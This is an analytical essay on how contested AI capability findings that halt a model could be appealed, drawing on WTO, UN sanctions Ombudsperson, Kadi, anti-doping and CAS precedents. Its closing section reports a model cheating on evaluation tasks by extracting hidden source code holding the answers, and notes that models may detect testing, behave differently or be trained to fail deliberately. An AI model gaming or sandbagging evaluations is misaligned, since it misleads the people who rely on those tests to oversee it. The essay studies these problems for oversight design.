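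The Appellate Body also rejected, as too demanding, the panel's requirement that new evidence reach a "critical mass" that called the fundamentals of existing knowledge into question. It was enough for new science to cast doubt on whether the old evidence still allowed an objective assessment. That dispute concerned a provisional ban, but a similar rule would suit an appeal against a halt. The developer would have to show that the evidence no longer supported the finding, which is easier than proving that the model lacks the capability.

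After hearing the case, reviewers may uphold the finding, annul it, send it back to the declaring body or substitute their own. Annulment removes the basis for the halt, but it doesn't show that the model is below the trigger, and the body may decide again with better reasons. If reviewers send the case back, they should say what the body must redo and whether the halt continues in the meantime. If they have reliable facts, substituting their own finding ends the dispute sooner. They can correct an arithmetic error themselves, but a conflict of interest may call for a new test.

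Courts are often reluctant to substitute their own judgement for that of the body they are reviewing. As a rule, EU judges can't replace a Commission decision with their own, according to *Understanding Limits of Judicial Review* (2014). Likewise, when the International Court of Justice reviewed Japan's whaling programme, it never said how many whales Japan could reasonably have killed.

### The invented case under each standard

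Suppose three of the 13 completed tasks had appeared online before the developer trained the model. The developer points this out, and the declaring body answers in one sentence, citing no evidence, that the leak made no difference.

Reviewers who check only procedure and authority would uphold the halt, because the body had the power to act, used the right test and heard the objection. The reviewers could intervene only if the agreement also required the body to give full reasons.

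Reviewers who check the evidence would find nothing to support that one sentence. Without the three leaked tasks, the score is 10 out of 17. A model with a true success rate just under 50% would do at least that well about 31% of the time, compared with 13% for the original score. The reviewers would probably annul the finding and send the case back. But if the body had consulted competent specialists, and most of them had explained why the leak didn't matter, they would uphold the halt even if they found the minority's view more convincing.

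Reviewers who decide afresh could give the model reworded versions of the three tasks. If it completed all three, they would have good reason to think it had not merely memorised the answers, and they could confirm the halt. If it failed all three, the score would be 10 out of 20, exactly at the trigger, and they would have to decide for themselves how to interpret that result.

The outcomes might not differ if the dispute is about how certain the declaring body had to be. If we treat every true rate as equally likely at the start, 13 successes in 20 make it about 90% likely that the rate is at least 50%. That would satisfy a treaty that requires the capability to be more likely than not, but the same result would fail under a treaty that allows at most a 5% chance of a score this high from a model below the trigger, because a model just below it has about a 13% chance. A body that ordered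 a halt under the second treaty would have exceeded its legal authority, and reviewers could annul the finding under any of the standards.

### How far to trust the experts

The main argument for deference is that judges lack the expertise to assess the science. The WTO panel admitted that it could not evaluate the data itself, and then had to choose between advisers who disagreed. Judges who second-guess a competent laboratory may replace a good answer with a worse one. Close review can also anger states. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until, in December 2019, the body could no longer decide appeals. One US complaint was that the body had reviewed panels' findings of fact, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*.

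But experts make mistakes, and they have interests of their own. In the whaling case, the evidence suggested that the need for funding had helped to shape a supposedly scientific programme. Specialists also made the error over titanium dioxide. AI testers may hope to work for the developers they assess, or be attached to a test they designed. A judge who couldn't have run the evaluation can still notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. In the Kadi judgments on UN sanctions, EU judges insisted on checking the factual basis of a decision even where security was at stake.

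The parties could appoint technical specialists to the review body, which would weaken the argument for deference, but they might struggle to find them. In the hormones case, the panel identified only six available people with extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party objected to each of them. The pool of people who can evaluate the most advanced AI models may be just as small, and many of them probably work for a developer or would work for the declaring body.

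## Showing the affected party the evidence: the UN sanctions Ombudsperson

The developer in the invented case could point to three leaked tasks only because it had the test records. A declaring body might refuse to hand them over, since a state's spies could have supplied some of the evidence and some of the test material could be dangerous. The United Nations has the same problem with its terrorism sanctions, which often rest on intelligence that governments won't publish. It uses an official called the Ombudsperson to gather what evidence states will share, question the person under sanctions and advise on whether the sanctions should continue.

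### Sanctions without notice or hearing

In 1999 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1267, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban. Later resolutions extended them to Al-Qaida and then to Islamic State. A committee of the Council's fifteen members keeps the list of sanctioned people, and every state must freeze their assets and stop them from travelling. In the early years a government proposed a name, the committee approved it if no member objected, and the person might learn of it only when a bank froze an account. Nobody had to give the person reasons or a hearing. Anyone who wanted to come off the list needed a government to take up the case, and a single committee member could block the removal.

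In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the EU froze his assets. He sued, and the EU's lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that merely carried out a UN decision. In *Kadi and Al Barakaat v Council and Commission* (2008), the European Court of Justice disagreed and held that EU judges must review every EU measure against fundamental rights, including one that copies a UN list. The EU did not have to warn Kadi in advance, because a warning would have given him time to move his money. But it did have to tell him the grounds, either when it froze his assets or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them and judges could review them. The EU had told him nothing, so the court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but kept it in force for up to three months to let the EU correct its procedure.

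The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and kept the freeze. He sued again, and in *Commission v Kadi* (2013) the European Court of Justice held that the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and that the person doesn't have to disprove them. The authority need not produce all the information behind its reasons, but it must have evidence for at least one reason that is enough to justify the freeze.

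The court accepted none of the allegations against Kadi. One was that firms he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists. The court found this too vague for Kadi to answer, because it did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. The other allegations were specific enough, but Kadi had rebutted them in detail and the EU had no evidence to counter his rebuttals.

The 2013 judgment also lets judges see confidential material and decide for themselves whether security requires the authority to withhold it from the person concerned. If security doesn't require this and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, the judges decide the case without it. If withholding is justified, the person may receive only a summary, and the judges must consider whether evidence he could not answer deserves less weight.

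By then the UN committee had already removed Kadi from its list, in October 2012, after a review by the Ombudsperson.

### How a delisting request works

The Security Council created the office in December 2009 by resolution 1904, in response to complaints about the lack of due process, according to the Charity & Security Network. The first Ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. Lang (2021), in *Non Judicial Adjudication in International Law*, traces the negotiations and concludes that a court was never a realistic prospect. At first the Ombudsperson could only present the arguments to the sanctions committee. In June 2011, resolution 1989 let the Ombudsperson recommend an outcome and gave that recommendation real force.

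A listed person or organisation, the petitioner, applies directly to the Ombudsperson, with or without a lawyer. The Ombudsperson then asks the relevant states for evidence, especially those that proposed the listing (the designating states). This stage lasts four months. The Ombudsperson can extend it by two months, or shorten it if no designating state opposes the petitioner's request. In practice it is usually extended, and it lasted six months in all six cases whose dates appear in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024).

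The Ombudsperson then holds a dialogue with the petitioner, which lasts two months and can run to four. The Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, passes questions back and forth, and normally travels to interview them in person. In *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, Malanjum (2024) calls such interviews critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. States can obstruct them. The United Nations' *Letter dated 16 December 2021 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (2021) describes a case in which a state said it would block an interview, and the Ombudsperson had to hold it by video.

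The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report with a recommendation. The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, and takes no position on whether the committee was right to list the person originally. National court rulings are relevant, but Malanjum does not treat their findings as binding and examines the information they were based on. Of the standards of review, this is closest to de novo review, except that the Ombudsperson has no investigators with legal powers and depends on the information states choose to send.

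If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list. If the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. Lawyers call this rule *reverse consensus*. Any member can, however, have the question sent to the Security Council, and the sanctions then remain until the Council decides. The five permanent members have vetoes there, so any one of them could in principle keep a name on the list. No member appears to have used this route, and the committee does not appear to have overruled a recommendation to delist.

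Yassine Chekkouri's petition took fourteen months. The Ombudsperson sent it to the committee on 23 June 2023, finished gathering information on 23 December, submitted a report on 23 April 2024 and presented it to the committee on 21 June. Chekkouri was delisted on 23 August, 63 days later. Another petitioner waited just over thirteen months before being refused, and both men remained under sanctions throughout.

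### The record so far

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, and 102 had completed the full procedure, ending in a committee decision. Malanjum counts 71 successful petitions and 31 refusals. The successful petitions removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. The committee removed another name after a petition on 21 February 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025), and the United Nations announced one more removal on 9 June.

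A success rate of about 70% is high for a body that reviews security decisions. Either the committee's early listings were often weak or many petitioners had changed since they were listed. The Ombudsperson looks only at the present, so the figures don't show which. The rate has also fallen. The United Nations had counted 65 successes and 23 refusals by December 2021, which leaves 6 successes and 8 refusals in the nearly three years after that. These later numbers are small, and the strongest cases may have come first.

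Petitions have become rarer. The office had received 78 by January 2017 (Marchi-Uhel 2017, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*), but only 33 more in the following seven years. It received none between late March and late September 2024. Malanjum suspects that many people on the list have never heard of the procedure, a problem no AI developer under a halt would have.

Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022). UN Secretary-General Guterres reappointed him until 13 February 2027, the longest that UN rules allow (*Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, 2024). The office's mandate expires on 17 June 2027, about four months after his term ends, unless the Council renews it.

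### What the Ombudsperson lacks

The Ombudsperson's first difficulty is getting the evidence. The office has 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one made for a single occasion. These set out how the Ombudsperson may use the material, but they don't oblige a government to send any. In two cases that ended in 2024, seven states never replied to the Ombudsperson's requests, and others opposed a delisting without giving reasons. Malanjum complained that designating states sometimes took a "hands-off" approach and did too little to defend listings they had asked for.

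He responded by refusing to count states' silence against the petitioner. If states send nothing, he wrote, one possible explanation is that nothing exists to justify the listing. This rule gives a government a reason to reply, because a listing it will not defend may lapse. He also asked states to send any evidence that helps the petitioner, along with the evidence against them.

Petitioners used to receive only a summary of the Ombudsperson's analysis. In 2021 the office and the committee began sending them the comprehensive report, with sensitive passages redacted, and resolution 2734 of June 2024 made this a rule, whether the petition succeeds or fails. Malanjum says petitioners now receive a nearly complete account, redacted only for security. This is an improvement, but the report arrives after the decision. During the dialogue, when their answers could still change the result, petitioners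 rely on what the Ombudsperson is free to tell them. Malanjum holds that a petitioner should know "the core of the information" behind the listing and be able to respond to it.

The public learns much less, because the office does not publish its comprehensive reports and never reveals the names of unsuccessful petitioners. Malanjum has suggested publishing redacted reports in successful cases, though he accepts that states might then share less information. The committee can also remove names without a petition. In February 2026 it delisted Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group that had led the overthrow of Syria's government in late 2024. The UN notice reprinted the old entry, which still described the group as aligned with Al-Qaida.

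The office is also not fully independent. The Ombudsperson works as a consultant, and the same division of the UN Secretariat administers both the office and the committee it advises. He does not control the office's spending, and in March 2024 its staff still reported to managers in the Secretariat. He is not entitled to the UN travel document that his staff carry, and border authorities often do not recognise the certificate he has instead. Lang lists the lack of independence among the features that distinguish the office from a court.

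The Secretariat replied in November 2023 that it had put informal safeguards in place, including a commitment that staff supporting the Ombudsperson would work on nothing else. Malanjum answered that such safeguards depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the Secretariat. He asked for a different legal status, with authority over staff, and said it would cost little. In Resolution 2734, the Security Council told the Secretariat to strengthen the office further, but three months later Malanjum reported that the structural problems remained. No deputy can take over if the Ombudsperson falls ill or leaves.

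Finally, the procedure covers only one sanctions list. When the Council moved the Taliban names to a separate list in June 2011, the people on that list lost access to the Ombudsperson (United Nations, 2024). They and people under most other UN sanctions must use the focal point, a Secretariat office that passes requests to governments. Resolution 2744, adopted in July 2024, gave the focal point a larger role in gathering information, but the office still makes no independent recommendation.

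The European Court of Justice took account of the Ombudsperson in 2013 and still found that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. A review body for AI would face the same objection if it could only make recommendations, or if the institution it reviewed controlled its budget and staff. Reverse consensus would solve much of the problem with recommendations. On a council of the United States and China, a recommendation to lift a halt would take effect unless both states agreed to keep the halt, so the developer's home state could block any attempt to overturn the recommendation. The rival state would probably see this as a reason to reject the rule.

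### What an AI file would contain

In an AI case, the affected developer already has its model's weights and would want to keep them from the reviewers, some of whom might come from rival states. The weights can stay out of the case file, because testers can run the model on the developer's own machines and record what it does.

Dangerous test content could include working attack code that the model wrote, or laboratory instructions for making a pathogen. Hiding this output from the developer achieves little, because the developer can ask the model for it again. The risk is that the file leaks to others, including the states taking part in the appeal. The case for hiding the test tasks from the developer is stronger, because a developer that has seen them could train its next model to pass or deliberately fail them.

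Intelligence is the hardest evidence to disclose. Suppose a state learns from someone inside a developer that the company has kept a stronger version of its model from the testers. Disclosing even the allegation alone might identify the informant.

Three methods could give the developer something to answer without disclosing the whole file. The simplest is a written summary, which is quick to produce and safe to share, but its value depends on how detailed it is. "The model performed above the trigger on long research tasks" is no easier to rebut than the allegation about the unnamed Albanian firms. Even a summary that gave the score of 13 out of 20 would not have revealed the three leaked tasks.

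A second method, which British courts use in cases that involve secret evidence, is to appoint a lawyer with a security clearance, called a special advocate. The advocate reads the secret file and argues for the excluded party, but after reading it generally needs permission to discuss the case with that party. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this procedure only where the party knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. The court considered a hearing unfair if the disclosed part of the evidence contains only general assertions and the decision depends mainly on the secret part.

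An advocate could test the intelligence about a hidden model by asking how the informant knew, whether anyone had confirmed the report and what the state had left out. But an advocate would struggle to identify which tasks had leaked into the developer's training data, which can't be determined from the tasks alone. The parties would also dispute who grants the clearance, since Washington and Beijing are each unlikely to trust an advocate cleared by the other. They would have to agree on a small panel of advocates before any case arose, much as the Ombudsperson negotiates access with each government in advance.

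The third method is inspection in a secure room. US courts often use a version of it in patent cases, where one company's experts read a rival's source code on a computer with no network connection. Here, a few named engineers from the developer would read the tasks, the instructions given to the model and the record of every attempt. They would leave their phones outside, and staff would check their notes for task content on the way out.

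Somebody must also compare the tasks with the training data to find a leak. The developer won't want to hand over its data and the declaring body won't want to release its tasks, but the engineers could bring a searchable index of the data into the room. A search for identical passages would miss reworded or translated tasks, so the engineers would also need time to look for close matches.

The engineers will remember some of what they read. The agreement could bar them from training work for a year, but that would be hard to enforce and would deter the people who know the model best from taking part. It is safer to replace the tasks they inspect. Writing 20 new research tasks would be expensive, but it would probably cost much less than halting a leading model by mistake.

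For most capability findings, the secure room is the best of the three options, because the disputed evidence is a test and the developer's engineers are most likely to spot any flaw in it. Cleared advocates suit evidence that comes from intelligence. A summary should accompany both, since the developer's directors and home state also need to know the case against the developer.

### The least a developer must be told

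The two *Kadi* judgments suggest that the developer should learn, at a minimum, which version of its model the body tested, when, and with which edition of the test. It should also learn how many tasks the model attempted, with what tools and instructions, and how the testers scored each attempt. Without these facts, the developer could not discover that the testers had used a withdrawn edition or counted a failure as a success.

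The affected party should receive the reasoning that leads from the score to the finding, including how certain the body had to be to make it. It should also see any results that count against the finding, as Malanjum asks of states, and be told in general terms what the body has withheld and why. The body should provide all of this in writing, unlike the verbal evidence in the Fable 5 dispute.

If the body can't disclose even the substance of a piece of evidence, reviewers should not let the finding depend on it. This rule could force them to lift a justified halt, because a state with proof that a model is dangerous might refuse to risk exposing its informant.

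Showing the affected party the evidence should usually be easier than in a sanctions case. A sanctions listing often concerns payments made years earlier, which nobody can repeat, while a declaring body can test a model again. It can use intelligence to decide where to look, then run its own test and base the finding on results the developer can inspect. If an informant reports a hidden version of the model, inspectors can demand access to it without saying who told them.

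The difficulty remains when a developer or its home state denies that the version exists or keeps inspectors out, because intelligence may then be the only evidence available. The agreement could make refusing access a separate violation. A halt could then be based on the refusal, which the developer knows about and can answer.

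## Disputed laboratory results in anti-doping

A declaring body that relies on a test instead of intelligence will have to defend the test, as sports authorities have long done. A laboratory reports a banned substance in an athlete's urine, the athlete says the laboratory made a mistake, and a panel of lawyers decides who is right. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, writes the rules, and sports federations and national agencies copy them from its *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021). A new edition, the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

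### From the bottle to the appeal

The athlete gives urine in front of an official, divides it between two bottles marked A and B, and seals both. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 6*, New Zealand's version of the rule, allows only laboratories that WADA has accredited or approved to establish a positive result directly. The laboratory analyses the A sample first. If it finds a banned substance, it tells the agency that ordered the test, which checks whether the athlete had a medical exemption and then notifies the athlete.

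The notice names the substance and explains the athlete's right to have the B sample analysed, watch the laboratory open it and request the laboratory's records. The agency may also suspend the athlete immediately, as Russia's agency did with the figure skater Kamila Valieva during the 2022 Winter Olympics.

Normally the same laboratory analyses the B sample. If it does not find the substance again, the case based on that sample ends. If the laboratory does find it, or if the athlete waives the second analysis, the agency has sufficient proof of a violation. The agency does not have to show that the athlete meant to cheat, because fault affects the length of the ban but not whether a violation occurred. The B sample is a good check for contamination during the first analysis but a poor check on the method, since the same chemists using the same technique can repeat a mistake.

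An athlete who disputes the charge gets a hearing before a national panel or one within the sport. Athletes who compete internationally can then appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. WADA can also appeal, including against a decision in the athlete's favour. During the Olympics, special CAS panels aim to rule within 24 hours.

### Who has to prove what

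The agency must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which takes into account how serious the allegation is. This standard is stricter than the balance of probability, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not, and less strict than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Code does not express the standard as a percentage.

*Article 3* of New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard for laboratories, so the agency does not have to prove it. The athlete can rebut this presumption by showing a departure from the standard that "could reasonably have caused" the positive result. The burden of proof then moves back to the agency, as the table shows.

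| What is in dispute | Who must prove it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| The athlete broke the rules | Agency | Comfortable satisfaction |
| The laboratory departed from the standard | Athlete | More likely than not |
| The departure might explain the result | Athlete | Could reasonably have caused it |
| The departure did not cause the result | Agency | Comfortable satisfaction |

Suppose a laboratory left a urine sample in a warm room over a weekend. The athlete would have to show that this probably happened and that warmth could reasonably produce the substance in question. The agency would then have to show that warmth had not produced it in this case. A technician's signature on the wrong line of a form would not help the athlete, because that error could not have caused the positive result.

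A similar rule would have helped the developer with the three leaked tasks. Once the developer had shown that the leak could reasonably have raised the score, the declaring body would have had to prove that it had not.

The presumption in favour of the testers is harder to justify for AI capability tests. WADA's laboratories earn it by passing inspections and correctly analysing samples whose contents WADA already knows. A new declaring body would have no such record. It would also need a detailed written standard for capability tests, because a developer cannot prove a departure from an unwritten one. Until it had both, the declaring body could reasonably be required to prove from the start that it had tested the model properly.

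### Decision limits and the guard band

For most banned substances, any quantity in the sample is a violation, according to French Business Law's *Article R232-43 of the French Sports Code*. A few have a threshold, often because athletes may take them as medicine. For example, athletes may inhale the asthma drug salbutamol up to a set dose, and its threshold is 1.0 microgram per millilitre of urine.

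Because every measurement contains some error, the laboratory reports a positive result only above a higher figure, the *decision limit*. The gap between the threshold and the decision limit is the *guard band*, a margin that makes it unlikely that measurement error alone will produce a positive finding:

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × standard uncertainty

The standard uncertainty describes the typical size of the measurement error. WADA uses the largest value it allows a laboratory to have at the threshold, which for salbutamol is 0.10 micrograms per millilitre. Adding 1.645 times this value to the threshold of 1.0 gives 1.1645, which WADA rounds up to two significant figures, making the decision limit 1.2. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* reports that WADA clarified this rounding practice in 2019. Technical document TD2022DL sets these limits, and German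 Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists the document with the date 1 January 2026.

The factor 1.645 comes from the bell curve that measurement errors usually follow. About 5% of readings on this curve are more than 1.645 standard uncertainties above the true value. An athlete whose urine contained exactly 1.0 microgram would have about a 5% chance of a reading above 1.1645, and rounding the limit up to 1.2 cuts this to about 2%.

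In the invented case, the standard uncertainty of a score from 20 tasks is about 11 percentage points for a model at the 50% trigger. The guard band would be about 18 points, which puts the decision limit at about 68%. The model's 13 successes (65%) would fall below that limit, so the declaring body could not have ordered a halt. Fourteen successes would be enough under this formula, but an exact calculation is slightly stricter. A model with a true rate of 50% completes 14 or more tasks about 6% of the time, so a body that required this chance to be no more than 5% would need 15 successes.

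A guard band of this size would protect developers but considerably increase the risk to everyone else. A model with a true success rate of 60%, clearly over the trigger, would complete 14 or more tasks only a quarter of the time. Anti-doping authorities can accept clearing an athlete slightly over the threshold, since the worst result is usually an unfair race. States that fear a dangerous model may not accept missing it three times out of four. They could reduce both kinds of error by paying for more tasks. With 200 tasks, the decision limit would fall to about 56%, and the test would miss few models at 60%.

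The guard band also doesn't help when a trigger depends on a single success. If the parties agreed to stop training once a model had built one working weapon of a specified kind, the trigger would resemble a ban on a substance with no threshold. Any dispute would be about whether the success was real, for instance whether a human had helped, and the size of the measurement error would not matter.

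Athletes can dispute a decision limit, although the Code presumes that the limits WADA approves are scientifically valid. In *Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013), an Estonian skier had tested positive for growth hormone, which the body also makes naturally. The CAS panel accepted the test but not the limit that separated natural from suspicious results, because it had doubts about the researchers' sample sizes, their statistical model and how they had excluded some data. It overturned the ban, although it thought much of the evidence pointed to doping. A developer could challenge the decision limit for a 50% trigger in the same way if the declaring body had underestimated the error in its test.

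### A new hearing in Lausanne

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) reviews doping cases de novo, with full power under rule R57 of its *Code of Sports-related Arbitration* to review the facts and the law. The panel can replace the decision with its own, or annul it and send the case back. It may refuse evidence that a party could have produced earlier, but it can otherwise hear witnesses and experts who did not appear at the first hearing. A new hearing can therefore repair many procedural mistakes. For example, if the first panel wrongly refused to hear the athlete's expert, CAS can hear the expert itself.

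In a 2013 case, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) accepted that it might exceptionally defer to the panel that first heard a case if that panel had better technical expertise. But according to Football Legal, it ruled this out where the rules come from the World Anti-Doping Code. CAS still presumes that the laboratory's work is sound until the athlete gives it a reason to doubt it, and it does not analyse the urine again.

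Critics say CAS is too close to the sports bodies that appear before it. The International Olympic Committee founded it. A council now oversees its work and finances, and draws up the list from which the parties must choose their arbitrators. Sports federations and Olympic committees appoint the council's members, directly or indirectly. In an appeal, each side usually nominates one arbitrator, but a CAS official appoints the chair. An athlete may face a federation before a panel drawn entirely from a list that federations helped to shape.

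CAS and its defenders reply that each arbitrator must be independent of the parties and disclose anything that might cast doubt on that independence. A party can challenge an arbitrator within seven days of learning of a reason for doubt. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that sports bodies influenced the appointments. It held, by five votes to two, that this did not show that the arbitrators on the list lacked independence.

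That reply is adequate when a single arbitrator is biased, because that arbitrator can be replaced, but it is less adequate when the list of arbitrators is slanted. The problem could be worse in an AI agreement, because a few powerful states might appoint the reviewers, fund them and appear before them. If the list needed approval from states without leading developers, it would at least be harder for those few powerful states to choose all the reviewers.

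### What the courts required of CAS

An athlete who loses at CAS can challenge the award in Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Supreme Court, often called the Swiss Federal Tribunal. The court can set an award aside only for a few listed reasons, such as an improperly formed panel, an unfair hearing or a conflict with public policy. Public policy covers only the most basic values of a legal system, and even an obvious mistake about the facts is not enough, so a scientific error by the panel will normally stand.

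New evidence can occasionally reopen a case. *Federal Supreme Court Annuls CAS Award in Jordan Chiles Case* reports that on 23 January 2026 the Swiss court set aside the award that had cost the American gymnast her bronze medal from the Paris Olympics. The court sent the case back to CAS, whose panel had to consider the new evidence but otherwise kept its full power of review. The dispute was about scoring, not doping, but the same remedy would help a developer who learned after losing an appeal that test tasks had leaked.

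Two European courts found in 2025 that the limited review of CAS awards was not always enough. The first case concerned Caster Semenya, a South African runner. World Athletics, which governs her sport, required her to lower her natural testosterone level to compete internationally in women's events. She challenged the rules, not a laboratory result, and lost at CAS in 2019 and before the Swiss court in 2020.

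The CAS panel was seriously concerned that an athlete could take every prescribed dose of medication and still exceed the new limit of 5 nanomoles of testosterone per litre of blood. Semenya's level had varied between 0.5 and 7.85 while she was taking medication under an earlier limit of 10. The panel nevertheless dismissed the risk as speculative, and said it might look at the matter again in another case. The Swiss court did little more than note that reservation.

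In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held by fifteen votes to two that Switzerland had violated Semenya's right to a fair hearing. According to its press release, *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (2025), her case called for a "particularly rigorous examination" because a sports body had imposed CAS on her as the only tribunal and the dispute concerned civil rights that Swiss law treats as fundamental. In the Court's view, the Swiss judges should have dealt with the doubts that CAS had left open.

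The judgment did not strike down the testosterone rules, and the court declared her discrimination complaint inadmissible because it fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction. Bastianon and Colucci (2025) point out that the court also did not decide whether CAS is independent. One judge wrote separately that the court should have examined that question first.

Three weeks later, the EU court that had decided the *Kadi* cases ruled in a case involving RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club. The club had sold a company a share in the economic rights to some of its players. FIFA, which governs world football, prohibits such deals, so it fined the club and temporarily barred it from registering new players. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the sanctions. When the club argued that FIFA's rules broke EU law, the Belgian appeal court treated the CAS award as final.

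CAS had considered EU law and found the rules justified, but no court in the EU had been able to check its conclusion. In *Royal Football Club Seraing* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court must be able to review an award when the dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU. The national court must check whether the award complies with the fundamental rules of EU law, including those on competition and free movement, and must be able to grant interim measures and end a violation.

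In this review, the national court examines how CAS interpreted the law and applied it to the facts, but it may take the facts "as established and assessed by the arbitration body". A Belgian judge therefore need not decide whether a laboratory measured a drug correctly. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration*, an article on the judgment, warns that the ruling invites courts to interfere with awards outside the usual procedures for annulling or enforcing them. Courts in different countries could also reach different conclusions about the same award.

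A developer based in Europe could use both judgments to argue that a court must be able to examine a halt, since states would have imposed the review body on it just as sports bodies imposed CAS on Semenya and Seraing. The argument would be of little use to a developer in the United States or China, where neither court has jurisdiction. It might also succeed too late. Semenya went to CAS in 2018 and won in Strasbourg in 2025. Seraing's sanctions dated from 2015, and in 2025 its case still had to return to a Belgian court.

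### Where the comparison with urine fails

The two bottles contain the same urine, and the athlete cannot change it after sealing them. A developer can likewise preserve a model by copying its weights exactly. In one way this is better than a B sample, because testing does not use up the copy.

A model's score depends on more than its weights. A model may fail a research task in one hour but complete it in five, or succeed only if the testers let it run its own code. It may also answer differently when the testers repeat the same instructions. Two teams could therefore test identical copies and get scores of 40% and 65% without either making a mistake.

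This also makes the uncertainty harder to calculate. Chemists can add a known amount of salbutamol to clean urine and see how far their readings differ from it, but nobody has a model whose true success rate on long research tasks is known in advance. The guard band for 20 tasks therefore covers only chance, not faults in the test itself.

Anonymity would be difficult too. The French provision requires samples to reach the laboratory without the athlete's name, but experienced testers would probably recognise a leading model from its answers even if its name were withheld. The model might also detect that it was being tested and behave differently, a problem that does not arise with urine samples.

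An AI equivalent of the B sample would have to preserve the whole test as well as the model's weights. Without a full record of the test conditions, nobody could tell whether a lower score in the developer's rerun meant that the first result was wrong or that the second test was harder.

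## Repeating a contested AI capability test

In 2026, two testing organisations each published widely different scores for a model they had tested, and neither had made a mistake. METR, a non-profit research group, got three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by changing how it counted the model's cheating. ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, got two results for GPT-6 Astra by changing the software around the model. In an appeal, a developer and a rival state could each have chosen the score that suited them. Repeating the test would not have helped until they agreed on how to run and score it.

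### Whether cheating counts as success

METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the model runs. METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

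In June, METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which puts Sol's estimated time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

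Counting cheating as failure assumes that only the permitted route shows the capability. This may understate what the model can do, since a model that finds a shortcut doesn't need to try the permitted route. Counting it as success assumes that only the result matters, which overstates the model's research ability if it can't do the work once someone closes the loophole. Excluding the cheating attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample. That was a poor assumption here, because METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks.

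The right scoring rule depends on the trigger. A stolen answer is weak evidence of research ability, but if the trigger concerns cyberattacks, breaking into the hidden files might be the capability the parties were worried about. If a treaty had set its trigger at a time horizon of 100 hours, Sol would have exceeded it under one scoring rule and fallen short under the other two, though the interval around 71 hours would have left much open to dispute.

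METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. A review body would want to know that the developer supplied part of the evidence. METR also believes that a model's instructions affect how often it cheats, so a second laboratory using different instructions could get a different estimate even under the same scoring rule.

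### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. A program called a *harness* shows the model each game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for Astra of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard score shows how Astra compares with other models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows how well it plays with the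 memory features its developer designed for it.

Another setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 54.8% at "high" and 38.6% at "medium". With the Provider Adapter, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". If a score of 50% had been a capability trigger, testers using the Standard harness could have found Astra above or below it by changing only this setting.

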